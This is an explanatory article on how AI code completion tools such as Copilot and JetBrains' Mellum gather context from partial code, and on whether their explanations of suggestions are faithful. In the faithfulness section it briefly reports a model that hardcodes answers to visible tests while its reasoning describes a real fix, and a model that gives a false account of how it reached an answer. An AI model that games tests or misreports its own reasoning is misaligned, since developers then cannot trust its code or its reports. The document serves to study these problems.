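# Transparency of AI code completion: what users want to know about how a model infers intent from partial code

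## What code completion does and what it means to explain a suggestion

AI code completion is a code editor feature that proposes code as a programmer types, without a request in words. The editor sends the unfinished code to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, and shows the result as a suggestion the programmer can accept or ignore. GitHub Copilot, which runs inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), is a widely used example. Completion was still Copilot's most used feature in October 2025, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

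Suppose a programmer is writing billing code for a shop, in the language Python, and has got this far:

```python
import pricing

def order_total(order):
    return sum(

def print_receipt(order):
    print("Total including tax:", order_total(order))
```

A programmer has typed `sum(`, and the editor suggests the rest of the line in dimmed text: `pricing.price_with_tax(item) for item in order.items)`. The helper function `price_with_tax` is defined in another file, `pricing.py`, which the programmer had open a minute earlier. The half-written function does not mention tax, but the programmer intended to include it. Murtaugh and Holland (2025), in *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions (preview)*, describe this as one of the pleasures of using the product: Copilot "suggests the code that was in your head". It also raises the question of how the tool inferred this intent.

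### From keystroke to accepted text

Language models read and write tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a symbol, so a name like `price_with_tax` usually takes several. The code before the cursor is the prefix, and the code after it is the suffix. Here the suffix contains the receipt function, with its phrase about tax. The context is everything the editor sends to the model for one suggestion. It normally includes more than the prefix and suffix, and can contain snippets from other files and a record of recent edits.

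According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the editor responds to a keystroke by first checking whether the new character continues the suggestion on screen, then whether a stored suggestion fits, and then whether it can use a request still running from the previous keystroke. It makes a new request only if all three checks fail. To do so, it gathers context, formats it into a prompt (the text that the model receives) and calls the model. It then tidies the indentation and syntax of the output and decides whether to show one line or several. The suggestion appears at the cursor as ghost text. By default in VS Code, Tab accepts it, Escape dismisses it, and a shortcut accepts only the next word.

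Stored suggestions complicate explanation slightly, because the text on the screen may have been generated for an earlier version of the file. Many usable suggestions are also never shown. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that the cloud service of the toolmaker JetBrains shows only about a third of the completions that still fit the code when they arrive. Users accept about 30 percent of those shown, or roughly one in ten of all usable completions.

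Ghost text of this kind only adds code at the cursor. A next edit suggestion predicts both where the programmer will make the next change and what it will be, and it may replace or delete existing code. GitHub Next's *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions* explains that ordinary completion works from the current version of the code, while next edit suggestions also use the history of edits. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) gives the full prompt for one such case. In the function `feed_penguin(penguin, fish)`, a programmer deletes `fish` and types `fo`. The context includes that edit as a before-and-after record. The model completes the new name as `food`, applies it to two later lines of the file, and updates a call in a second file.

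Copilot's next edit suggestions began in February 2025 as a preview that worked close to the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes their extension to the whole file a year later. Until the unified model of November 2026, Copilot used separate models for completion, nearby edits and distant edits, and the editor always queried the completion model first. In an example from the Microsoft teams, a programmer types `Fa` in a file about penguins and fish. The completion model, which can only extend what is already there, offers `FastingPenguin`. The unified model can replace typed characters, and it corrects `Fa` to `Fish`. A user who wondered why Copilot suggested `FastingPenguin` would need to know about the editor's fixed order of calls as well as the model.

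"Inline suggestion" covers both ghost text and next edit suggestions: any AI suggestion that appears in the editor as the user types.

### Completion beside chat and agents

In chat, by contrast, the programmer writes a request and gets a reply. A coding agent also starts from a written request, but it then works through a task over many steps, editing files and running commands. Current tools offer completion, chat and agents together. VS Code's documentation recommends inline chat for a focused edit that the user can describe, the Chat view for questions and larger changes, and a separate window for handing tasks to agents, with inline suggestions available throughout.

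The balance between completion and agents has shifted quickly. In March 2025, users of tab completion in the editor Cursor outnumbered users of its agents by 2.5 to 1, according to InfoQ (2026). By spring 2026, Cursor 3 had a new interface built around managing agents, although users can still switch back to the full editor. Cursor's co-founders Truell and Asif write in *Meet the new Cursor* that most of their own code now comes from agents. Completion has become one of several ways to work with AI, though Microsoft was still running live experiments on a new Copilot completion model in late 2026.

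For the purpose of explanation, the important difference is the written request. Someone who has asked an agent to "add tax to the order total" can hold the result against that sentence. With an inline suggestion there is usually no such sentence. The programmer's intent, meaning what they are trying to make the code do, may show in a function name or a comment, or may exist only in their head. (A comment can state it outright, and VS Code's documentation encourages users to write one.)

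The unified Copilot model returns either an empty response or a series of edits, each with a file, a line number, the lines to delete and any lines to add. This format has no place for a justification, so any explanation in words has to be generated separately.

### Three questions inside "how did it know?"

Vendors tend to describe the whole process with one verb. GitHub's October update note, *GPT-4.1 Copilot code completion model* (2025), announces a better ability to "infer your intent from code context". That may be a fair summary of the effect, but a user who asks how the tool knew what they meant could be asking any of three questions, and the answers come from different sources.

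One question is what the editor showed the model. In the billing example, this might be the current file, a snippet of `pricing.py` and a few recent edits. The question has a definite answer, because ordinary software assembles the context as text, and anyone with access to the request could print it. The source code for VS Code's inline suggestions is also public, so outsiders can study how the editor builds the prompt. The penguin prompt ends with standing instructions to continue the developer's work, to put edits near the cursor first, to return nothing if there is no good candidate, and to avoid undoing the last change unless it contains an obvious error. When Copilot leaves an odd-looking edit alone, the reason could be that last instruction more than any inference about what the programmer intended.

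Another is what the model learned in training. The suggestion in the billing example refers to `order.items`, which appears nowhere in the code above. Unless a snippet from another file supplied the name, the model filled it in because orders in other people's code tend to have a field called `items`. In this shop's code the field might be called `lines`, and then the suggestion would fail. So it matters to the user whether a detail came from their own project or from patterns learned in training, and the ghost text doesn't show which.

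The last is what the model computed from the two. Both the snippet of `pricing.py` and the receipt's phrase "including tax" suggest a total with tax. One of them may have been decisive, the model may have needed both, or the function name and the import may have been enough on their own. A complete printout of the context cannot settle this, because it shows what the model was given but not which parts affected the suggestion.

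Research on interpreting models has a similar division. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort the field's methods by whether they trace an output to features of the input, to training data or to components inside the model. The two divisions don't match exactly, because tracing an output to its input means measuring how much each part mattered. That is already a question about computation, and a record of what the editor sent can't answer it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three families of methods rely on much the same techniques, the most direct of which is to remove something and see what changes. One can test the `pricing.py` snippet by deleting it from the context and calling the model again, but testing a single training example this way takes far more computation, because the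 model has to be retrained without it. Approximations that need less computation exist for training data, but a programmer waiting for a suggestion can still learn about the context much more easily than about the training.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the programmer accepts the line, opens a chat and asks why the total includes tax. The reply is that the receipt further down prints a total including tax. A colleague might sensibly give the same reason, but the model that wrote the line might have produced exactly the same code with the receipt deleted, simply because `price_with_tax` was in the context. The chat may also run on a different model, with different context.

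The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Either property can occur without the other. The chat's reply is also post-hoc, meaning that the same model or another one wrote it after the output. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a system trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations, which may not be faithful.

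A model can give a plausible but false account of how it reached an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different method in the part of the computation they traced. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. The fuller account on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add through a separate process, with no requirement that the two agree. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now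 an old model, and Anthropic's method captured only part of the computation even on short prompts.

The same mismatch can occur in code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a failure in which a model's written reasoning contains a genuine analysis of a bug, but its "fix" is a table of hardcoded answers to the visible tests.

In that case a programmer could at least notice that the explanation doesn't match the code. In the sum and tax examples, the output is fine and the explanation fits it, so reading more carefully does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right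 and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they look more sensible when the answer is right, but the highlights would not show how the model decided.

A better test, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes, is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the receipt was the reason for the tax, changing its text to "Total before tax" should change the suggestion. By this standard, the paper finds that models' explanations of their own answers carry useful information, which counts against dismissing them all.

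How far to trust such self-explanations remains in dispute. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call them highly plausible but questionably faithful, because a model generates them by the same process as any other text, with no access to a record of how it made its prediction. They also doubt many existing tests of faithfulness, since a model can answer from its training without using the input, and small changes in wording can alter its output for unrelated reasons. In the billing example, a single edit to the receipt would therefore be weak evidence either way. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show which changes to an input would reverse their own decisions. Larger models did this more faithfully. One style of prompting made the explanations closer to human reasoning but less faithful, which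 is a reason for caution about any tool whose makers tune its explanations to please the reader.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so all of them would fail a strict enough test, and the practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use. A programmer who wants the tax helper to stop appearing needs to know which file in the context it came from, but doesn't need an account of everything else the model computed.

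## What programmers ask about the suggestions they get

In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) asked 43 employees of a large international technology company what they would want to know about AI that writes code. Copilot was new then, and few engineers had tried it. The models have since changed, but the list of questions is still useful because the researchers counted anything people wanted to understand, including practical matters like what to type and which programming languages the tool can handle.

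### Nine workshops and a fictional engineer

The 43 participants met online in nine workshops of three to six people, each lasting an hour or slightly more. Three workshops, with 14 participants in total, dealt with autocompletion, three with translating code between programming languages, and three with turning a plain-language request into code. Copilot generated the code for the autocompletion and plain-language workshops, and a research model called TransCoder generated the translations.

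Each group read about Alex, a fictional software engineer whose team was starting to use an AI system. The facilitator asked the participants to imagine they were Alex and write their questions on virtual sticky notes. After seven minutes, they grouped similar notes, and each person could cast up to three votes for the questions that seemed most important. In the autocompletion workshops, the example was a function that counts prime numbers.

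Two of the researchers then developed a set of categories for the questions. They began with lists from earlier studies of other kinds of AI and added a category when a question fitted none of them. They ended up with eleven, ranked by how often participants asked each kind of question:

| Rank | Category | What the questions are about | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | What the model can take, or should get | "How specific does the input need to be to get a good output?" |
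| 2 | Output | What the model can produce | "Will there be automated tests generated?" |
| 3 | How (global) | How the model works in general | "How exactly does it generate code?" |
| 4 | Performance | Quality of the code, speed of the model | "How confident is the AI about the solution?" |
| 5 | How to | Changing the input to get better output | "How can I get the AI to write more efficient code?" |
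| 6 | Control | Settings and preferences | "Can I tune the translation?" |
| 7 | Why / why not | Why a particular output appeared, or failed to | "Why didn't my input work?" |
| 8 | Data | What the model learned from | "What data was this trained on?" |
| 9 | System requirements and impact | Conditions and costs of using the system | "What is the energy consumption for using the model?" |
| 10 | Limitations | What the model cannot do | "What scenarios does it cover or not cover?" |
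| 11 | What if | What would happen if the input were different | "What to return if the input is invalid?" |

Questions about input were the largest category, at about 16 percent of the total, compared with the 9 percent or so that an even split would give each category. Someone in an autocompletion workshop wondered whether Alex should write small functions that are easy to name or document large ones at length. Sun and colleagues note that input was not a prominent concern in earlier work on AI that supports decisions, where the input is often fixed. For instance, a system that scores loan applications gets the same form every time. A code model works from whatever the programmer has written, and its users want to know what they should write.

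A vendor could answer most questions in the top five categories without looking at any particular suggestion. When asked what documentation for such a tool should contain, participants most often mentioned examples and tutorials. An explanation of how the model operates ranked ninth out of twelve topics.

### What makes people ask why

"Why" questions ranked seventh. Surprising or suspicious output prompted most of them. One participant in an autocompletion workshop asked, "How did the AI recognize the function from comments in this task?" The programmer in the billing example could ask a similar question about tax, where the code is correct and the surprise is that the tool inferred what the programmer wanted.

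Other "why" questions came from doubt. A participant in one of the plain-language workshops asked why the AI thought its code satisfied the requirement. The challenge may have been fair, since a mock-up from the study shows a function described in its opening comment as counting prime numbers, but the code only checks whether a single number is prime.

The programmer who asked about the comments wanted to know what caused the output, but the one who asked about the requirement may have wanted either that or just a reason to believe the code was right, which a few tests could have provided.

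The seventh place of the "why" category also understates people's curiosity about how the model interprets code. Sun and colleagues reserved that category for questions about one specific output. They put "how the model comprehends the user input" under how the model works in general, along with a question from an autocompletion group about how the tool analyses untagged text. Both concern how the model infers what a programmer meant from what they wrote. The same people might well have asked a "why" question if they had been looking at a strange suggestion in their own file.

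Questions about training data ranked eighth. Sun and colleagues suggest that the answers help people judge what a model is good for and whether it has learned from code like their own.

### What the ranking can and cannot show about demand

Frequency is a poor measure of importance. A person can have five minor questions about input and care more about a single other question, such as whether the company may legally use the code. The participants voted on importance, but the ranking is based only on the number of questions. It also combines all three uses, so the order for autocompletion alone could be different.

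The researchers chose an imaginary scenario because most of the engineers had no experience with such tools. Newcomers naturally begin by asking what a tool accepts and produces, which someone who has used completion every day for years already knows. Daily users have also seen far more odd suggestions than a workshop with one example could offer. "Why" questions usually come from surprise, so they are probably more common in daily use than the ranking implies.

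The participants were also not typical programmers. Forty of them, or 93 percent, had worked with AI in their jobs, partly because the researchers gave priority to people who had. Eighteen were researchers or data scientists. This background could have led participants to ask more questions about training data, because they knew it mattered, or fewer, because they already had a good idea of the answer. Participants with less programming experience asked fewer questions overall. Sun and colleagues think they may have had trouble recognising what they needed to know or putting it into words. If so, the fact that they asked fewer questions is weak evidence that they needed to know less.

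### Questions from people using the tools

Some users ask without being prompted by a researcher. In *How to maximise the Copilot's context awareness?*, a post on GitHub's community forum, nikitakunevich asked what context Copilot uses and whether it matters which files are open in the editor. The user also asked about the "relative weights" of the different factors, in order to get better at supplying Copilot with context from the project. These questions cover both the model's input (the files) and its computation (the weights).

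A reply on behalf of Copilot's developers said that the tool drew its context from the editor, including relevant code in other open tabs, but did not mention the model's weights. A year later, another user read in VS Code's documentation that Copilot also used "related files" and asked in the thread exactly which files those were. Someone else thought a publicly traded company would never reveal such details, but the code that assembles the context for VS Code's inline suggestions is now public. One thread cannot show how many users care, but this one does show a user wanting a causal answer for a practical purpose.

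In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers through five days of their normal programming in May and June 2025. The developers used Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, with an added assistant that offered unprompted advice on code quality. It did this when a developer gave the editor's AI an ambiguous instruction, declined an AI edit, or committed changes (recorded a finished piece of work in the project's history). A small notice appeared first. Developers who opened it got a suggestion in the chat panel, with a title, a short rationale and some code, and could also see what context the assistant was using.

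Even so, Kuo and colleagues report that the developers needed to understand why a suggestion had appeared at that moment and how the assistant had interpreted their code. The developers also asked for a confidence level with each suggestion. The paper gives no counts for these requests, so nobody can rank them against the categories from the workshops. Timing had no category of its own in the earlier list, but it makes sense that it would come up once a tool starts interrupting people. With ghost text, the timing would often depend on the editor, which decides when to call the model.

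Developers also had a practical reason for wanting to know how the assistant interpreted their code. One received advice to remove repetition that the program needed, and others saw suggestions that did not follow the conventions of their field. Ten of the 15 found it easy to see how the suggestions related to what they were doing, but only four rated them as reliable and seven felt comfortable accepting them.

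The study was small, its participants already knew JetBrains products, and the assistant gave advice in a chat panel instead of completing lines. It is therefore better evidence of what professionals ask about unrequested help in general than of what they want to see beside ghost text.

In *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, a research agenda from November 2026, Melo argues that current assistants often explain what the generated code does when they should explain why it suits the project, what the alternatives were and what the trade-offs are. A typical tool might justify reorganising a function only with "for readability". Melo would like it to name the duplication it removed, the project convention it followed, the tests that protect the result and any remaining risk. One participant in the field study similarly complained that the review of a commit merely summarised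 the changes and presented the summary as suggestions.

In the billing example, an explanation of this kind might be that other totals in the shop's code use `price_with_tax` and that the total on the receipt is supposed to include tax. The programmer could check both facts and would then have good reason to accept the line, but neither fact may have influenced the model. Melo also wants tools to explain why they used a particular piece of context, which is a separate demand and harder to meet. The agenda draws on earlier research and has no new data on users, so it is best read as a proposal about what developers need.

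### Different reasons for asking

People who ask "how did it know?" can have quite different reasons, and an answer that satisfies one may be useless for another.

Many want to check that the code is correct. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers that runs a large annual survey, asked how much people trust the output of AI tools in their work. Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48 percent said they trust it when they can easily verify it, 7 percent trust it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12 percent do not trust it for most work. The site presents the results as a jump in trust from 31 percent to 87 percent in one year. The 87 percent includes everyone who expressed any trust, however conditional, and the two surveys appear to have offered different answers, so the conditions people attach to their trust are more informative than the total.

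In the same survey, 93 percent said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 16 percent now visit the site more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than the year before. These figures are about AI answers in general. A chat answer can link to the page it relied on, but a completed line often has no single source, so the 93 percent figure does not show that programmers want links beside ghost text. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which republishes figures from the survey, also warns that the respondents chose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide.

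Knowing what caused a suggestion often doesn't help a programmer check whether it is correct. In the billing example, the suggested line adds up one price per entry, so it may leave out the quantity when a customer orders several of the same item. Reading the line carefully or running a test would reveal that mistake, but learning that the helper came from `pricing.py` would not.

A faithful explanation matters most when a programmer wants to steer the tool. To get better suggestions, they have to know what to change, and a false explanation can have them rewording the receipt when it had no influence on the suggestion. Steering may also have been the most common motive in the workshops, where three of the six most frequent categories (input, "how to" and control) were about what to give the model or how to set it up. Sun and colleagues conclude that participants wanted an understanding they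 could act on. Participants who saw mock-ups that highlighted uncertain lines or the input behind an output liked both and wanted ways to respond.

Licensing questions are about where code comes from and on what terms a company can use it. Workshop participants wanted documentation to cover the licences of the training code and any restrictions on using the output. Someone in an autocompletion group asked whether the tool was pulling code from websites or generating something new. They may have been worried about copying, or just interested in how the tool works.

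Privacy questions concern what leaves the programmer's machine. One workshop question was whether Alex could use the system in a closed-source project, meaning one whose code is not public. Companies can address part of this concern through settings. GitHub (2025) introduced a preview that let customers on its business plans make Copilot on its website ignore chosen files, such as any called `secrets.json`. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announces that the Copilot app and command-line tool now apply such rules too. An administrator can therefore keep a file out of the context in advance, but a programmer who wants to know what a particular request contained would still need to see that request. Melo notes that more context can make suggestions fit a project better, but that issue reports, commit messages and design documents may hold information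 that should never go to an outside model.

Some people ask in order to learn about the code or the tool. A beginner who accepts the billing line may not know how Python's `sum` works with a `for` inside the brackets. A clear explanation of the code would help even if it did not accurately describe how the model produced the line. Accuracy about the model matters when people are learning about the tool, because a wrong explanation can teach them a habit that doesn't work. In the field study, one developer came to see the assistant as good at spotting repeated code and handling types, apparently just from using it.

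Plain curiosity is the hardest motive to measure, because someone who asks "How exactly does it generate code?" may just want to know or may hope to write better prompts. None of these studies separates the two motives.

### Speed without explanation

Many developers may not want an explanation at all, at least while typing. One participant in the field study wanted suggestions with "no need for explanation text", although another asked for detailed comments. After an hour of discussing how to phrase requests and what the model could handle, one workshop participant raised a more general objection, wondering how this differed from learning another language.

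In the field study, after a developer declined an AI edit, the assistant could offer the reasoning behind the edit or a different approach. Developers dismissed 62 percent of these 39 notices and opened 31 percent. One developer compared the experience to advertising. They opened 52 percent of the 155 notices that appeared after a commit, when they had finished a piece of work. These figures suggest that a developer who has just rejected an edit usually wants to get on with the work. They do not directly measure interest in explanations, because those who dismissed a notice may have been busy or may have stopped caring about the edit.

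People have also been willing to use these tools without trusting them. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, the share of developers using AI rose from 76 to 84 percent while trust fell from 40 to 29 percent. If a lack of explanations was putting people off, it wasn't enough to stop adoption. In the 2026 survey, the most common use of AI in development was generating code in areas the developer already knew, at 67 percent. Someone who knows the area can often read and judge a short suggestion faster than they could read an explanation of it.

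Explaining every suggestion would also be wasteful, because users reject most of them. Melo proposes measuring the time and effort a developer needs to reach an informed judgement about a suggestion, but warns against simply trying to reduce them. A very short time can mean the developer accepted the code without really checking it.

One compromise is to show nothing by default and explain on request. Developers in the field study liked deciding for themselves whether to open a suggestion. But people mostly ask "why" when something looks odd, so a line that leaves out the quantity but otherwise looks normal would not prompt anyone to ask.

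## What the editor sends to the model

For Copilot's first few years, outsiders could only guess what it used besides the file on the screen, because the extension that connected it to VS Code was closed software. In a master's thesis, Thakkar (2023) noted that there was "little public understanding" of what it takes to build such a tool. Thakkar had been surprised by how often Copilot correctly predicted the names of functions in other files. The model was trained on public code, which would not include the contents of a private project, so the extension had to be sending it more than the current file.

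To find out what the extension sends to the model, Thakkar took apart version 1.57. The installed code was compressed and almost unreadable, so Thakkar wrote tools to split it back into modules, labelled the interesting ones by hand, and altered one function to make the extension log what it was doing. GitHub has since replaced the model, and the software around it has changed a good deal. The early design is still worth knowing because it is simple enough to follow step by step and later systems use many of the same ideas.

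### Inside an early prompt

The prompt opened with a comment giving the path of the current file. Next came code from another open file, also written as a comment and introduced by the words "Compare this snippet from", and then the prefix. The extension sent the suffix separately and by default set aside about 15 percent of the available tokens for it. (Models need fill-in-the-middle training to make use of code on both sides of a gap.) For the billing code, everything before the cursor would look roughly like this:

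```python
# Path: orders.py
# Compare this snippet from pricing.py:
# TAX_RATE = 0.2
#
# def price_with_tax(item):
#     return item.price * (1 + TAX_RATE)
import pricing

def order_total(order):
    return sum(
```

The function `price_with_tax` is now a few lines above the cursor, in the text the model has to continue. Its name would be a natural thing to write next, even for a model that had never seen this shop's code before.

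Code from other files could take up most of the prompt. In one prompt that Thakkar captured, the snippet from another file was 2,196 characters long, while the programmer's own code before the cursor was 923. GitHub wrote in 2023 that models fast enough for Copilot could process only about 6,000 characters at a time. The extension gave each candidate part a priority and added parts until the prompt was full, so it could leave out a useful snippet for lack of room.

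The extension also estimated whether a request was worth making, partly from the last character before the cursor. An opening bracket, as in `sum(`, raised the estimate and a closing bracket lowered it, so punctuation partly explains why a suggestion appeared when it did.

### Matching by shared words

The extension chose the snippet from other open files in the same language. It slid a 60-line window down each file, compared the text at every position with the file the programmer was editing, and kept the most similar window from each.

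The comparison used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens two pieces of code share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. Tokens can be words. For example, splitting `def load_user(id, db)` and `def load_order(id, db)` at spaces, underscores and punctuation gives the sets {def, load, user, id, db} and {def, load, order, id, db}. The sets share four words and contain six distinct words in total, so the similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67.

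The measure ignores word order, repetition and meaning. A function that starts `def fetch_customer(key, conn)` might do the same job as `load_user`, but the two share only one word out of nine, `def`, so they score 0.11. The measure is fast, which helps because the editor may have to score many windows while someone is typing.

In the billing example, suppose `pricing.py` contains only the tax rate and the function shown above. Ignoring numbers and capitalization, the unfinished billing file has 11 distinct words and the pricing file has seven. They share `def`, `return` and `tax`, so the score is 3/15, or 0.2. Almost every Python file contains `def` and `return`, so `tax` is the only shared word that indicates a common subject, and it is in the billing file only because of the text on the receipt.

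The receipt can therefore affect the suggestion regardless of how the model interprets it. The word `tax` could help the editor select the snippet, and the snippet could then lead the model to include the tax. Without that word, the score falls to 2/15, or about 0.13, and another file might replace `pricing.py` in a crowded prompt. A programmer who deleted the receipt and saw the tax disappear from the suggestion would not know whether the model had relied on the receipt or the editor had stopped sending the snippet.

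With few files open, though, a score of 0.13 would probably have been enough for the match to be included. When GitHub's engineers tested how good a match had to be, a very low threshold produced the best suggestions. One of them explained that even a poor match was "better than including nothing at all". GitHub credited the use of open tabs with a 5 percent relative increase in how often users accepted suggestions. This modest overall gain may have come mostly from cases like this one, in which the right name was in another file.

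GitHub was also experimenting in 2023 with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of code, so that a search could find related code with different wording. It illustrated the limits of matching by words with three Python snippets. Two mention a king's location, but one is about chess and the other about a coronation. The third is also about chess but never mentions a king, so matching by words would pair the first chess snippet with the coronation instead of with the other chess snippet.

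Open files still affect Copilot's suggestions. VS Code's current documentation suggests keeping a small, correct example of an unfamiliar library open in a related file. It also warns that suggestions can repeat mistakes from the surrounding code. Copilot can presumably copy mistakes from an example in another open tab too.

### Suggestions that answer an earlier keystroke

In the pipeline that the VS Code team published in November 2025, when it open-sourced inline suggestions, the editor first makes its three checks for a suggestion it can reuse. It collects material from the current file, open files and the rest of the workspace only if all three fail.

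The three checks come first mostly for speed. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports more than 61 billion successful model requests in 90 days, an average of almost 8,000 a second. There would be many more without the checks.

The suggestion on the screen may be based on an earlier version of the file. Suppose the editor sends a request when the programmer has typed `su`, and the programmer reaches `sum(` before the reply arrives. If the reply begins with `m(`, the editor can show the rest. If the programmer then types `pri` and this matches the suggestion, the remaining text stays on the screen. By now the file has changed several times, but the model has received only the version that ended in `su`.

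Reusing a stored suggestion usually makes no difference, because a few characters rarely change what the programmer wants. But it can spoil an experiment. Someone who wonders whether the receipt's text led the model to include tax might change that text to "Total before tax", go back to `sum(` and see the same suggestion. That could mean that the receipt had no influence, or that the editor reused a suggestion stored before the change. Editors differ in how much of the file they compare before reusing a suggestion, so a fair test needs a new request to the model.

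Copilot's new unified model makes more use of storage because one response can contain several edits. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* explains that the editor stores the later edits and shows each one when the programmer accepts the one before it. In the penguin example, the model wrote the change to the second file before the programmer accepted the new name `food`, so accepting the name displayed that change but did not influence it.

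With the older arrangement of separate models, one suggestion could require several model calls. For distant edits, Duvvur and colleagues used one model to choose the line and another to write the change. In the worst case, the editor made four calls, one after another, before it could show a suggestion. The unified model handles all these cases in a single request, according to VS Code's second post on the project.

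According to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026), the unified model was available by December 2026 to paying Copilot users who had next edit suggestions switched on. Other users may still get suggestions from the older models, whose prompts are built differently.

### What recent edits add

For next edit suggestions, the context also includes a record of what the programmer has just changed. Imagine that the last edit in the billing file was this one:

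```diff
-    print("Total:", order_total(order))
+    print("Total including tax:", order_total(order))
```

The format is a diff, which marks the old version of a line with a minus sign and the new version with a plus sign. The edited file shows only that the receipt mentions tax. The diff also shows that the programmer has just introduced tax, which makes it much more likely that the total should now include it. If the programmer had instead been removing tax from the code piece by piece, the same line on the receipt might be the next thing to delete.

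In an example from GitHub Next, a programmer adds a setting called `remoteName` by copying the block for an existing setting and changing the name. The file then contains two similar blocks that don't quite fit their surroundings. If the editor sends only the file, the model has to infer which block is unfinished, whereas the edits show that the second block is new and that the programmer has started to adapt it.

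The edit history can also contain text that is no longer in the file. If a programmer pastes a password and deletes it a few seconds later, the diff in the next request may still include the deleted line, unless the software filters it out. Anyone who checks only the current file to see what was sent to the server could miss it.

Besides the history, the unified model's prompt contains snippets the programmer recently viewed, the current file with numbered lines, and a three-line block showing the cursor's position. Just viewing `pricing.py` can therefore affect what the model suggests. The cursor block goes last for speed, because the cursor moves with nearly every keystroke and the server can reuse its earlier work only on the part of the prompt before the first change. The order of the parts doesn't indicate their importance.

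Each part also has a limit. In May 2026, ulugbekna (2026), in *NES*, a change to VS Code's public code, gave the figures for next edit suggestions: up to 2,000 tokens for recently viewed documents, for instance, and up to 1,000 for the edit history. One part could not use what another left over. The change introduced an experimental alternative, switched off by default, in which four parts share 6,000 tokens. The editor deals with them in a fixed order:

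1. information from language tools, which analyse code to find definitions and types
2. recently viewed documents
3. neighbouring files
4. edit history

Each part gets its own share plus any tokens the earlier parts didn't use. If the recently viewed documents took only 1,200 of their 2,000 tokens, and every other part used exactly its share, the edit history could grow from 1,000 tokens to 1,800. How far back the edit history sent to the model goes therefore depends on the length of the files the programmer has been reading. The current file has a separate allowance.

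Language tools can find context that word matching misses because they follow the program's structure. For example, they can find a function's definition even if its file shares no other words with the current one. A change by dbaeumer (2025) registered Microsoft's C++ extension as a source of context for Copilot, with an optional setting to include its information in next edit suggestions. Two people working on the same file could therefore send different prompts because only one has that setting switched on.

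### How JetBrains chooses context

JetBrains uses its own family of completion models, called Mellum, and has documented in detail how it gathers context for them. The models are small, with four billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and accept up to 8,192 tokens. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, describe several methods for filling that space. The most elaborate has five steps:

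1. Collect candidate files in order of their distance from the current file, measured in steps between folders.
2. Cut each file into overlapping chunks of several lines.
3. Take a piece of the same size from around the cursor.
4. Score every chunk by how many tokens it shares with that piece.
5. Put the highest-scoring chunks into the prompt, whichever files they come from.

The score is called "intersection over union" and has the same formula as Jaccard similarity. Mellum's version counts the word fragments that a language model reads, so `pricing` and `price` may partly match if the tokenizer splits them similarly. Pavlichenko and colleagues chose the measure because it needs far less computation than embeddings, and they aimed to answer 90 percent of requests within half a second.

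The early Copilot extension chose snippets from open files, so this method could not draw on a file the programmer had never opened. Mellum starts from the project's folder layout. If the billing code is in `shop/billing/orders.py`, a pricing file in the same folder is among the first candidates, and one in `shop/catalogue/` is two steps away, up to `shop` and down again. The candidates also include files the programmer has recently used. The researchers could not include those in the training examples, because a stored copy of a project doesn't record which files anyone had open. Instead, they trained the model on context collected by several methods, partly so that it would not depend on any one of them.

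JetBrains' choice of steps also leaves different gaps in the prompt. Five chunks of one long file could fill the prompt if they all score higher than anything in `pricing.py`, whereas the early Copilot extension took at most one window from each file. A programmer can't tell from the suggestion which kind of gap caused a missing name.

There is some evidence that project context helps. On the company's own test, which counts how many lines of a suggestion match the real code before the first mismatch, the base model scored 0.48. It scored 0.63 after further training that included project context. That training also taught the model to fill more realistic gaps, such as a whole function body, so the improvement can't be attributed to context alone.

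### What users can inspect

Microsoft released the code for Copilot's chat in VS Code in June 2025 and invited readers to explore what context the chat sends, how its prompts work and what usage data it collects. It released the code for inline completions that November. Programmers can now read the relevant files, which Thakkar had to reconstruct.

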